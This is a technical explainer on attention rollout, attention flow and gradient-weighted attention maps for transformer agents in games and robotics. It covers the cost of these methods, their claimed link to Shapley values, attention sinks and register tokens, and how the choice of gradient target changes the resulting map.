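For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema say that rollout takes O(dn²) steps and flow takes O(d²n⁴), where O describes how the number of steps grows, ignoring constant factors. The rollout figure fits the case where only the output token's row is needed, because multiplying one row by a matrix takes n² multiplications per layer. Multiplying whole matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ per layer. Flow has about dn² pipes, and its figure is the square of that number.

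For example, a 6-layer agent that splits each frame into an 11 × 11 grid of patches has 121 tokens per frame. If it attends over 101 frames at once, it has 12,221 tokens.

| | One frame | 101 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (n) | 121 | 12,221 |
| Rollout, dn² | about 88,000 | about 900 million |
| Flow, d²n⁴ | about 7.7 billion | about 8 × 10¹⁷ |

Adding the history multiplies the computation for rollout by about 10,000 and for flow by about 100 million. At a billion steps per second, rollout would then take about a second and flow about 25 years. Rollout may still run out of memory, because each attention matrix over 12,221 tokens has 149 million entries and needs about 600 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

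Real programs can be much faster than these formulas suggest. Metzger and colleagues ran flow on GPT-2, a language model with 12 layers, as it continued a prompt of about eight tokens. On a personal computer, the calculation took 1.38 seconds after the first new token and 2.09 seconds after the sixth. The time grew far more slowly than the fourth power of n, although fixed overheads probably dominate with so few tokens. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found that their version took about as long as other explanation methods on text. They say its main limitation is that running time increases with longer inputs, and add that such problems are generally hard to split across processors.

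Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking the flow network by skipping or merging layers, or by grouping tokens. In a game, grouping tokens would mean merging neighbouring patches or successive frames. Merging each 2 × 2 block of patches would reduce n⁴ by a factor of about 256, but in Breakout the ball and the paddle would more often share a cell. An agent that attends over past frames usually has a causal mask, which biases both methods towards early tokens unless one corrects for it.

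### Are attention flows Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) also give a theoretical argument for flow in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, claiming that it divides credit between tokens in a provably fair way. In game theory, Shapley values divide a payoff among cooperating players. A player's value is the average increase in the payoff when that player joins, taken over every possible joining order. The values always add up to the total payoff. A player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and two players who always add the same amount get equal shares.

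In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's version, the players are tokens from one layer, such as the input patches, and the payoff is the total flow through the tokens that have joined. They argue that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged, because tokens in the same layer aren't connected to each other. A token would then add the same amount to the payoff no matter when it joined, and that amount would be its Shapley value.

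Metzger and colleagues found a mistake in this argument. Two tokens without a direct connection can still share the limited capacity of a pipe elsewhere in the network. In the example, the ball and the score both depend on the 0.4 pipe from the output token to the score patch. The ball alone allows a flow of 0.5 and the score alone 0.4, but together they allow only 0.5. The ball adds 0.5 if it joins before the score and 0.1 if it joins after, which averages to 0.3. The score adds 0.4 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, which averages to 0.2. The output token always adds 0.5.

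The Shapley values of this game are therefore 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, whereas flow produced 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The Shapley values equal the rollout values here, but they generally wouldn't with other weights.

One could instead calculate a single flow to all inputs at once and give each token the amount that reaches it, which is closer to what Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof describes. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht show that this doesn't give a single answer, because many flows can have the same maximum total. In the example, the 0.4 that reaches the score patch can go to the ball, the score, or both in any proportion, so the ball's share can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on which solution the software returns. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a term to the problem that penalises nearly empty or nearly full pipes, which leaves exactly one solution. In the example, with the output token as the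 only source, that solution would give about 0.3 to the ball and 0.2 to the score.

Metzger and colleagues repair the claim more simply. They keep a separate maximum flow for each token and define the payoff of a group as the sum of its members' flows. Each flow is then a Shapley value, but they admit that this is trivial. The same definition turns any list of numbers into Shapley values, including raw attention weights and rollout values, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's further claim that rollout values can't be Shapley values of any game is too strong.

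Even a correct proof would concern only how the flow is divided. It wouldn't explain why a Breakout policy moved left, because the payoff being divided is the total flow, not the score or probability of "left". Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge part of this limitation when they write that total flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct. With a single output token as the source, it can't reflect confidence either. The edges leaving that token have a combined capacity of 1, and rollout shows that all of it can reach the inputs, so the total is 1 for every frame, however sure the policy is of its move. Swapping the final weights for "left" and "right" would make the agent do the opposite without changing the flow map.

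Attention flow can assign a low value to a token that strongly affects the output, as Metzger and colleagues found with a sentiment classifier. The classifier rated the sentence "John is a good killer" negative with a probability of 0.89. When they added a smiling emoji, the negative probability fell to 0.10 and the positive one rose to 0.59. Yet flow was still highest for "killer" among the ordinary words, and it was low for the emoji. Some individual heads sent all their flow to the emoji, but this did not show in the average over heads.

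Flow did better in their test with logical formulas. They trained a transformer to find values of a and b that make formulas true, and gave it "b or (a and not a)". The part in brackets can never be true, so only b matters. Flow gave that part a much lower score than b, even when they reversed the order. This agrees with the logic of the formula, but they didn't check whether changing the part in brackets left the network's answer the same.

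### A rollout map from a racing simulator

Researchers have also applied rollout to agents that drive simulated cars. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained agents to race without hitting barriers. They took an extra training signal from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a caption, and kept its weights frozen. Their danger score is the average similarity between the camera image and four captions describing danger, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

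To see what CLIP was using, Tetteh and Fleming applied rollout to its 12 layers and enlarged the resulting 7 × 7 map to cover the frame. They show three frames, one for each difficulty level. The map is diffuse on the empty track and bright around the barrel on the hardest level, where the barrel is directly in the car's path. The danger score rises across the three frames, from 0.619 to 0.622 to 0.634. They use the maps only as a rough check and warn against taking them as a faithful explanation.

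That caution is also justified because the driving policy never sees the image. It is a small network without attention that receives 64 numbers, such as the car's speed and its distance from obstacles. The map therefore shows something about CLIP but nothing about how the agent chooses to steer. Rollout uses only the image encoder's weights, so the same frame would give the same map whatever the captions said.

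Tetteh and Fleming (2026) later audited this kind of score in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, using cars whose policies had never received it. They compared moments shortly before a collision with collision-free ones from the same episodes. With the same version of CLIP, similarity to the danger captions did not rise before contact. A confidence signal based on the gap between the safe and danger captions did fall about 20 steps ahead, but it fell most when obstacles were far away. Negating the safe captions left the fall almost unchanged, and using captions about unrelated scenes reversed it. They conclude that the signal mainly tracks how much the image resembles a racing car on a track, which the safe and danger captions all describe.

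The audit doesn't examine the attention maps, so the bright region around the barrel may still reflect how CLIP processes that frame. One could test whether that region has anything to do with the danger score by painting the barrel out of the image and recalculating the score.

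## How should the heads be combined, and what do attention weights leave out?

Attention rollout starts by averaging the heads of each layer, which can hide differences between them. Suppose one layer of a Breakout policy has two heads. In the output token's row, head A gives a weight of 0.9 to the ball and 0.1 to the score display, while head B does the reverse. Averaging gives the ball and the score display 0.5 each, the same result as if both heads had split their weight evenly, so the averaged map can't show that these heads specialise.

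### Mean, maximum or minimum

If head A gives the ball a weight of 0.9 and the score 0.1, and head B does the reverse, taking the maximum over heads gives 0.9 for both tokens, and taking the minimum gives 0.1 for both. Either rule distinguishes these heads from two that split their attention equally, for which every rule gives 0.5. But the maximum keeps a head's high weights whether or not the policy uses that head. If the output projection, the linear map that mixes the heads' results, multiplied everything from head B by zero, head B's attention to the score could not affect the move, but the maximum for the score would still be 0.9.

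All three rules treat the heads alike. Swapping heads A and B leaves the map unchanged, so the map can't show which head the policy depends on. Gradient-weighted attention is meant to add this information by multiplying the weights by the gradient of a chosen action's score.

The maximum also tends to grow with the number of heads. In maps of the Minecraft agent VPT that take the maximum over 64 heads, a single head can make a token bright. If the maps took the minimum instead, one head with a weight near zero would darken a token that the other 63 weight heavily. Rollout requires each row to sum to one, and neither rule ensures this. In the example, the maxima add up to 1.8 and the minima to 0.2. Rescaling them gives 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, the same as the mean.

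Some programs also set the weakest weights to zero before multiplying the layers, which makes the maps look cleaner. Suppose the ball's patch in an 11 × 11 grid gets a weight of 0.1 and the other 120 patches get 0.0075 each. Keeping only the top 12 patches and rescaling raises the ball's share from 10 to 55 per cent, although nothing in the network has changed. The discarded patches held most of the original weight, and together they may have mattered more than the ball.

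Averaging the heads remains common. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) averages the last layer's heads in image models, and *NAS-PO* (An, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) does the same in a model that answers questions about pictures. *NAS-PO* also separates the total weight on the image from how that weight is spread within it. A heat map scaled to its own brightest patch shows only the spread. In a network like Lee and colleagues' Atari agent, whose input also includes returns, actions and rewards, the map would look the same whether the image patches got 90 per cent of the weight or 2 per cent. Printing the total beside the map would show the difference.

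### A large weight can carry almost nothing

The value vectors that a head blends can be long or short, and the attention weights don't show this. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the attention formula to take this into account. For one head, the result for token i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that token i gives to token j, and xⱼ is token j's vector. Wⱽ and bⱽ turn it into a value vector, and Wᴼ is the head's part of the output projection. Token j therefore contributes the vector αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ). Kobayashi and colleagues measure the contribution by the length, or norm, of this vector:

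‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = αᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

Suppose a head gives the score a weight of 0.8 and the ball a weight of 0.2, and their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.05 and 5 respectively. The weighted vectors then have lengths of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and 0.2 × 5 = 1. The score has 80 per cent of the attention weight but only about 4 per cent of the summed lengths.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT across 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT gives large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a paragraph, but the vectors from that token are short. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the class token, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. Within a head, lengths typically differed from the average by about 22 per cent. The weight alone is therefore a fair guide to the size of the contribution for ordinary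 words, and the worst errors involve a few special tokens.

This method also gives a better way to combine heads, which is to add a token's contribution vectors across all heads and then measure the length of the sum. In the two-head example, if head A's transformed vectors have a length of 2 and head B's have a length of 0.1, the ball's combined contribution has a length of at least 1.79 and the score's has a length of at most 0.29, so head B's greater weight on the score has little effect on the result.

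A vector's length still doesn't show how much it affects the move. A long vector may have no effect if the later layers don't use its direction, and a short one may change the move if the policy scores "left" and "right" almost equally.

### The residual connection is stronger than rollout assumes

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, a follow-up on BERT and similar models, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much of its own content a token keeps, which attention rollout fixes at half. Their mixing ratio is the length of the vector a token receives from other tokens, divided by the sum of that length and the length of the vector it keeps.

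| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights, residual fixed at 0.5 | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, actual residual, layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Tokens in BERT-base take about a fifth of their content from other tokens at each layer, whereas rollout assumes almost half. Replacing rollout's 0.5 with a different constant wouldn't be enough, because the share ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent across tokens and layers. It was also higher in models with fewer layers (37 per cent in BERT-tiny, against 15 per cent in BERT-large), which makes it hard to guess the value for a six-layer Atari agent.

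An error of this size can reverse a rollout map. In the earlier three-token example, rollout gave the ball 0.3 and the score 0.2. If each token keeps 80 per cent of its content instead of 50, the same attention weights give

- ball: 0.04 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.072
- score: 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.128

The score now ranks above the ball. The order reverses when less than 37.5 per cent of a token's content comes from attention, and BERT's average is well below that.

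Layer normalisation changes the proportions too. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by its own learned factor. The division scales all contributions equally, but the learned factors can change their relative sizes. Suppose the ball contributes (3, −3, 0, 0) and the score contributes (0, 0, 2, −2), which makes the ball's vector 1.5 times as long. If the learned factors are 0.1 for the first two entries and 1 for the last two, the ball's vector ends up only 0.15 times as long as the score's.

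In BERT-base, the average effect was small, lowering the mixing ratio from 22.3 to 18.8 per cent. But BERT normalises after adding the residual, whereas many later transformers normalise before attention, so their residual path bypasses normalisation. The figure may not apply to them.

Feed-forward layers process one token at a time, so they do not appear in an attention matrix. A feed-forward layer could combine the positions of the ball and the paddle into a signal that the ball will miss, or remove the ball's position from the token, without changing the attention weights in the same transformer layer. Kobayashi and colleagues left feed-forward layers for future work, so their 18.8 per cent applies only to the attention part of a transformer layer.

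### Deep rollouts lose detail

Multiplying attention matrices also makes the rows of the product more alike. Each new row of the rollout matrix is a weighted average of the previous rows, so the differences between rows can only shrink or stay the same. Once all the rows are identical, the map is the same for every output token.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured this contraction with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest sum of absolute differences between any two rows. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if some pair of rows gives weight to entirely different tokens. Biccari and colleagues trained transformers of different depths to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token for each, and averaged the rollout matrices over the test set.

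| Layers | Measured coefficient | Coefficient with perfectly even attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

The last column is 0.5 to the power of the number of layers, which is what rollout produces when every token attends equally to all tokens. The measured values are not much higher, so the speed of the contraction depends heavily on rollout's fixed 0.5. If tokens kept 80 per cent of their content at each layer, uniform attention would leave a coefficient of about 0.012 after 20 layers, thousands of times the measured value.

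The networks predicted age about equally well at every depth, even though the maps lost detail. Averaging over the test set may exaggerate the contraction, because differences between people can cancel out. A map for a single input may keep more detail.

Rows can be identical without being uniform. Biccari and colleagues call the average row the propagation profile. They measured its distance from a uniform row by summing the absolute differences. This distance was 0.13 to 0.16 in trained networks and about 0.018 in untrained ones, so training made some inputs stand out, though only moderately.

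Biccari and colleagues also compared the profile with an approximation to SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values for the prediction itself. On average, the two rankings shared 50 to 78 per cent of their top six measurements, depending on depth, whereas random rankings would share about 8 per cent. Across all 72 measurements, the rank correlation was close to zero. The highest-ranked measurements in a deep rollout map may therefore be informative even when the rest of the ranking isn't, but this evidence comes from one medical dataset with three training runs per depth. Biccari and colleagues don't treat the profile as an explanation of the prediction.

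Contraction would be a particular problem in chess. Leela's logit for a move depends on two squares, so if all rows were nearly identical, every legal move would have nearly the same map. With uniform attention, Leela's 15 layers would leave a coefficient of about 0.00003. Heads that follow piece movements give different squares different rows, which should slow the contraction, but Biccari and colleagues didn't test any game-playing networks. Contraction also adds to rollout's bias towards early tokens under a causal mask, because the first token can attend only to itself.

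### Attention sinks and register tokens

Because each row of attention weights must sum to one, many trained transformers put surplus weight on a few tokens regardless of the input. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks, and BERT's separator token is a typical example.

*ReLIC* (2024) describes a reinforcement learning agent that searches for target objects over many episodes. In one version, each head can attend to an added sink token whose value vector is zero. One head put all its weight on the sink during the first episode, which made its output zero, and shifted the weight to real input tokens in later episodes. A map of the real tokens alone, rescaled to its own maximum, would show a pattern even while this head was contributing almost nothing.

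Image models have a related problem. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2 per cent of the patch tokens in a large DINOv2 model had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens mostly came from uniform background areas and appeared as bright spots in attention maps. A simple classifier could recover a patch's position from 22.8 per cent of them, compared with 41.7 per cent of normal tokens. But accuracy at naming the type of aircraft in a photo from a single token was 79.1 per cent for the long tokens and 17.1 per cent for normal ones.

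Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss such a patch as an empty sink, or to read attention to it as a sign that the network is using that piece of background.

Their remedy is to add register tokens, extra learned ones that don't correspond to any part of the image and that the network discards at the end. The long patch tokens then disappeared, and one register was enough to clean up the attention maps. On a test of locating objects without labels, DINOv2's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4, but OpenCLIP's fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, so cleaner maps don't always make objects easier to locate.

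Darcet and colleagues saw tokens with unusually long output vectors only in the larger versions of DINOv2, but Baxevanakis and colleagues later found them in several small image models. They also found bright spots in attention maps where the output vectors were not unusually long, so checking vector lengths won't catch every artefact. Registers still cleaned the maps of the largest DINOv2, but the cause of the artefacts remains unclear.

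*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high-norm tokens to particular neurons and edits those neurons' activations in a trained network. This has a similar effect to adding registers but requires no retraining. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) uses such tokens to help generate images, on the view that sinks often reflect structured computation rather than noise.

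The closest evidence to games comes from simulated robots. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) mapped the attention from a robot policy's action tokens onto its three camera views. The same few cells received high attention in every frame of every episode. The 12 brightest cells, less than 5 per cent of the grid, received 31.9 per cent of all attention on the images. The cause was the pretrained image encoder's position encoding, which had extremely long vectors for a few cells (one had a length of 313, against an average of 22).

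Adding registers and other spare tokens didn't help at first, because the policy kept using the old cells. Larchenko and colleagues then edited the network during training, copying the position encodings of the brightest cells into the registers and replacing each original with the average of its neighbours. Afterwards, the maps followed objects and the robot's grippers.

Larchenko and colleagues' published before-and-after maps show different tasks on different colour scales, so readers can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the edit. The team also reports no evidence that these changes made the robot more successful.

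A sink can affect behaviour even if its value vector is short. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a related policy on simulated kitchen tasks. The token that marks the start of the input had the large attention weight and short value vector typical of a sink. Setting that vector to zero raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 percentage points in one set of paired runs and by 6.0 in another, although removing such a short vector would be expected to make little difference. The second increase is only barely distinguishable from zero.

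This policy also plans 50 actions at a time, with one token for each. Earlier researchers had described the first and last of these tokens as sinks. Zheng and colleagues found that the value vectors of these two tokens had ordinary lengths. Masking these tokens or setting their values to zero changed success by less than 4 points. Swapping in value directions from another scene lowered it by 3.2 to 7.2 points, whereas the same swap on two other action tokens lowered it by 28.4. This gap may be partly because the robot carries out only the first five planned actions and so never executes the last.

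Sinks also affect the choice of aggregation rule. Taking the maximum over heads preserves them, and discarding the weakest weights removes faint but relevant objects before it removes the sinks. If a sink stays in the same place, subtracting each cell's average over many unrelated frames removes it, but this also removes anything the policy always attends to for a good reason.

### A convolutional stem blurs the grid

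Even perfect attention weights can give a misleading heat map if the tokens don't match the cells it is drawn on. Many game-playing transformers pass the screen through convolutional layers, known as a stem, before attention starts. *Pretraining the Vision Transformer using self-supervised methods* mentions, as one reason to prefer convolutions, that vision transformers can need more experience to learn because they have fewer built-in assumptions about images. *StARformer* uses both designs, with plain patches in the part that handles a single step and convolution in the part that handles the sequence.

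The filter sizes and steps determine how much of the screen each token covers. The standard DQN encoder has three layers, with filters 8, 4 and 3 units wide that move in steps of 4, 2 and 1. After the first layer, each unit covers 8 pixels, and neighbouring units are 4 pixels apart. Each second-layer unit combines four of these across its width, so it covers 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels, and neighbouring units are 8 pixels apart. Each third-layer unit combines three of those, so it covers 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels. Each of the 7 × 7 tokens in the Action Q-Transformer therefore covers a region 36 pixels wide on an 84-pixel screen.

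The screen regions covered by neighbouring tokens overlap by 28 pixels, so a ball near the centre of the screen can affect 16 to 25 of the 49 tokens. The network could get the ball's position from any of them, so the brightest cell is not necessarily where the ball is. Stretching the 7 × 7 grid over the whole screen also shifts the outer cells. The top-left token's region is centred about 18 pixels from the top and left edges, but its cell on the heat map is centred about 6 pixels from them. An error of 12 pixels could easily matter for the paddle in Breakout.

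These are worst-case figures, since the learned filters may rely mostly on the middle of each region. Changing a few pixels at a time and recording which tokens change would show whether they do. *MaDi* (2023) describes a reinforcement learning agent that avoids the overlap by cutting a 96 × 96 screen into 144 separate patches of 8 × 8 pixels, so each token in the first layer corresponds exactly to its cell.

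### How much of this applies to games?

Most of these measurements come from language or image models.

| Problem | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Large weights on short vectors | BERT (Kobayashi and colleagues) and a simulated robot policy (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Residual share far from 0.5, effect of layer normalisation | BERT and RoBERTa (Kobayashi and colleagues) |
| Changes made by feed-forward layers | none of these works |
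| Rollout rows becoming identical | age-prediction networks (Biccari and colleagues) |
| Bright cells unrelated to the scene | image models (Darcet and colleagues, Baxevanakis and colleagues) and a simulated robot policy (Larchenko and colleagues) |
| Overlapping tokens from a convolutional stem | no measurement, but the filter sizes of Atari agents imply it |

Like game players, the robot policies choose actions from images in a simulator. But they build on large pretrained networks, and Larchenko and colleagues traced their bright cells to that pretraining. A small Atari agent trained from scratch may not have the same fault. To check, one could average its attention map over several hundred unrelated frames. A cell that stays bright over empty background is probably a sink or a store of information about the whole screen. The length of its value vectors would help distinguish the two,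 although, given Zheng and colleagues' result, even a short vector would not prove that the token has no effect.

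## How do gradients tie an attention map to a particular action?

Attention rollout and attention flow produce the same map whichever action a reader asks about. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) reports the same limit in image classifiers. If a photo shows a dog and a cat, rollout produces the same map for both labels.

Their solution uses gradients. The gradient of an action's score with respect to an attention weight measures how fast the score would change if that weight rose slightly and everything else stayed the same. It is positive if increasing the weight would raise the score, negative if that would lower the score, and zero if it would make no difference.

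### Weighting attention by its effect on one action

The simplest recipe comes from a follow-up by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*.

1. Choose one number that the network computes, such as the logit for "left".
2. Run the network on the frame, then work backwards from that number to get its gradient with respect to every attention weight in every layer.
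3. Multiply each attention weight by its gradient.
4. Set negative products to zero.
5. Average over the heads in each layer.
6. Add the identity matrix for the residual connection and multiply the layers together, as in rollout. The output token's row is the map.

In symbols, each layer's matrix is

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

where ∇A holds the gradients, ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative entries with zero. The running map R starts as the identity matrix, and each layer changes it to R + ĀR.

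The two heads from the Breakout example show the effect. Suppose the gradients for "left" are as follows:

| Head and token | Attention weight | Gradient for "left" | Product | Negatives dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ball | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| A, score display | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, ball | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, score display | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 | 0 |

Averaging the last column over the two heads gives 0.9 for the ball and 0 for the score display. The plain mean of the attention weights is 0.5 for each.

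The gradient also includes information that attention weights leave out. Write s for the action's score, αᵢⱼ for the weight that token i gives to token j, and f(xⱼ) for token j's transformed vector in that head. Then

∂s/∂αᵢⱼ = gᵢ · f(xⱼ)

where gᵢ is the gradient of s with respect to the attention layer's result for token i. A very short vector therefore gets a small gradient, however large its attention weight. So does a long vector whose direction the later layers don't use, which measuring vector lengths would miss.

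Multiplying the gradient by αᵢⱼ estimates how much the action's score would fall if the network lost token j's contribution in that head. It doesn't estimate the effect of moving that attention to another token. If the gradients for the ball and the score display were both 5, both tokens would appear in the map, but shifting weight from one to the other would leave the action's score unchanged. The estimate is reliable only for small changes. If the network reads the ball's position from several tokens and needs only one of them, each can have a gradient near zero.

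### What the negative values would show

In the example, the score display would be equally dark on the map whether it had no effect on "left" or counted against it. Head B's product of −0.9 means that attention to the score display makes "left" less likely, which may be why the policy goes right instead. A second map, made from the negative products with their signs reversed, would give the score display 0.45 and the ball 0.

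The order of averaging across heads and dropping negative values also matters. If one head has a product of 0.9 for a token and another has −0.9, averaging first gives zero, but dropping negatives first leaves an average of 0.45. Chefer and colleagues drop negatives first, so their maps can highlight a token whose overall effect on the action is zero.

### The units of the score can change the map

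Unlike rollout, this method doesn't rescale its matrices so that each row sums to one. The size of the gradients therefore affects how much weight a layer's attention has relative to the identity matrix.

In the earlier two-layer network, the output token gives 0.2 to the ball and 0.8 to the score patch, which took in content from the ball one layer before. Suppose the gradient is 1 for those two weights and for the score patch's attention to the ball, and 0 for all others. The map then gives

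- ball: 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.0
- score: 0.8

If the network's outputs were all ten times smaller, every gradient would be 0.1:

- ball: 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.028
- score: 0.08

Dividing all the estimated returns by ten moves the score above the ball in the map's ranking. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated return would still play exactly the same, because the division doesn't change the order of the estimates. The map changes because a route through two layers multiplies two gradients, while a direct route has only one. This matters in practice for agents that estimate returns, since the units of those estimates depend on how the designers scaled the game's rewards.

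The multiplication also counts some effects twice. The gradient for a first-layer weight already includes the effects of later layers, and the recipe then multiplies it by those layers' matrices. So the finished map is a heuristic ranking, and its values don't measure a change in any score.

### Relevance propagation

The 2020 method by Chefer and colleagues follows the same steps, except that it multiplies the gradients by relevance scores instead of attention weights. Relevance propagation computes these scores by assigning a total relevance of 1 to the chosen output and passing it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that contributed.

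Suppose a unit computes 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 6, so its output is 9. The gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b, because a small change in a has three times the effect of the same change in b. Relevance instead divides up the output that the unit actually produced. Since a contributed 3 of the 9 and b contributed 6, a gets one third of the relevance and b gets two thirds. Multiplying each gradient by its input also gives 3 and 6, so the two approaches can be made to agree in a simple linear layer, but they give different results in the rest of the network.

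The plain rule has two problems in transformers. An attention head multiplies its weights by the value vectors, and the rule passes the full relevance to both factors, which doubles the total. A residual connection adds two vectors, which can nearly cancel. If the two vectors contribute 100 and −99 to a sum of 1, their relevance scores are also 100 and −99, and such large scores make the calculation unstable.

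Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale both parts so that neither is negative and the total stays the same. In this example, the parts become about 0.503 and 0.497. This solves the numerical problem, but a contribution that lowered the sum now has almost half of the positive relevance. The gradients still have signs, so the method doesn't lose the direction of an effect altogether.

The 2021 version no longer needs this backward pass of relevance, which makes it much easier to program. It also covers cross-attention, where one set of tokens attends to another. In an object detector, for example, each detected object has its own query and therefore its own map over the image. The Action Q-Transformer likewise has one query per action, so the method would suit it well. For cross-attention, Chefer and colleagues rescale the accumulated attention because the gradients tend to shrink it relative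 to the identity matrix. They do not rescale it for self-attention.

### Which number should the gradient start from?

A policy has several quantities whose gradient could be used, while an image classifier has one obvious choice, the score of the predicted class. Different choices for the policy can lead to quite different maps.

The logit of the chosen action is the usual first choice, but the softmax depends only on differences between logits. An object that raises every logit equally will be bright in every action's map without affecting the move. Suppose the gradients for "right" in the Breakout example are 2 for the ball in head A, like those for "left", but +1 instead of −1 for the score display in head B. The recipe then gives these maps:

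| Target | Ball | Score display |
|---|---|---|
| logit of "left" | 0.9 | 0 |
| logit of "right" | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| "right" minus "left" | 0 | 0.9 |
| "left" minus "right" | 0 | 0 |

The ball dominates the maps for both actions, but the choice between them depends only on the score display. The difference between the two actions' logits is therefore a better target for explaining why the agent went right instead of left. Using this difference requires choosing an alternative action for comparison, and the second most probable action is a sensible default. The last row is blank because every remaining effect favours "right", so one should draw the difference in both directions.

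The gradients of Leela's logit for g1 to f3 are zero in the last attention layer for every row except those of g1 and f3, so the relevant rows don't have to be chosen by hand. Comparing two moves that share no squares involves four rows.

Probabilities look like a more natural target because they describe what the agent will do. With two actions, the gradient of the probability p of "left" is

∂p = p(1 − p) × (∂z_left − ∂z_right)

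where z stands for a logit. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the agent is undecided, about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and about 0.0001 at 0.9999. Once the logits differ by more than about 17, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the larger probability to exactly 1, and its gradient with respect to its own logit becomes zero. So the map fades precisely when the agent is most certain. The ball may be the whole reason for that certainty, but a slightly stronger signal from it has almost no room to raise the probability.

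Scaling the colours to the brightest patch doesn't fully correct for small gradients, because they also change the balance between direct and indirect routes. Taking the logarithm of the probability p helps with unlikely actions but not with near-certain ones, since the gradient still contains the factor 1 − p. The gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), contains neither p nor 1 − p as a factor. With two actions, the log-odds equal the difference between the logits. With more, they compare the chosen action with a weighted average of the others.

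Chefer and colleagues describe their target as one entry of a vector of class probabilities. Anyone adapting their method to a policy should check whether the code takes the gradient before or after the softmax.

A map for the state value shows what makes the agent expect a high or low return, so a ball about to fall past the paddle could be bright in it even if no action would still help. In networks that build Q(s, a) from a value and an advantage, every action's score includes the value, so whatever affects the value can hide the differences between actions. Subtracting one action's Q from another's removes the value and leaves the difference in advantage. A map for a single action can use that action's advantage minus the mean advantage over all actions.

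| Target | Use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of one action | what raises that action's score | includes effects shared by all actions |
| Probability | what changes the chance of the action | fades when the agent is certain |
| Difference between two logits, or log-odds | why this action rather than another | needs an alternative, or an average of alternatives |
| State value | what makes the situation good or bad | doesn't explain the choice of action |
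| Advantage | what makes an action better than average | only some networks compute it |

### Continuous and multi-part actions

A robot's action is usually a list of numbers, such as the force at each joint. Many policies compute a mean and a spread for each number and sample from the resulting bell curve. The simplest target for the gradient is then the mean for one joint, with a separate map for each direction of movement.

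The log-probability of the action taken is a poor choice if the agent always plays the mean. The bell curve is flat at its peak, so the gradient with respect to the mean is zero there, just as it is close to zero for a near-certain button press. Many policies also pass the mean through a tanh function to keep it between −1 and 1. If the mean is 3 before the tanh, the function shrinks the gradient to about a hundredth of its size, so the value before the tanh is a better starting point.

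Agents that use a keyboard and a mouse need a separate target for each part of the action. For a design like *TaskFrame*, whose key presses and camera turns share one attention row, this separation is the main benefit of gradients. The gradient of one key's logit gives a map for that key, and the gradient of the horizontal mouse movement gives one for that movement. The gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all the parts would give one map for the whole action, but any part the agent is certain about would add almost nothing to it.

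CtrlFormer is an example of how easily the choice of target can go wrong. Mu, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed this vision transformer to control simulated robots from camera images, with a separate policy token for each task. They call their visualisation method Grad-CAM, an older technique for convolutional networks, but the code in their appendix implements a gradient rollout, which combines the attention weights and their gradients from every layer.

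The code computes the gradient of the sum of all the model's outputs. If those outputs are the action, the sum combines the simulated walker's six unrelated forces, and a foot position that raises one force by 1 and lowers another by 1 would have a gradient of zero. But the function call suggests that the model is the image encoder, which produces 50 features for the policy network. If so, the map isn't tied to an action, because the sum of those features has no fixed relation to any movement.

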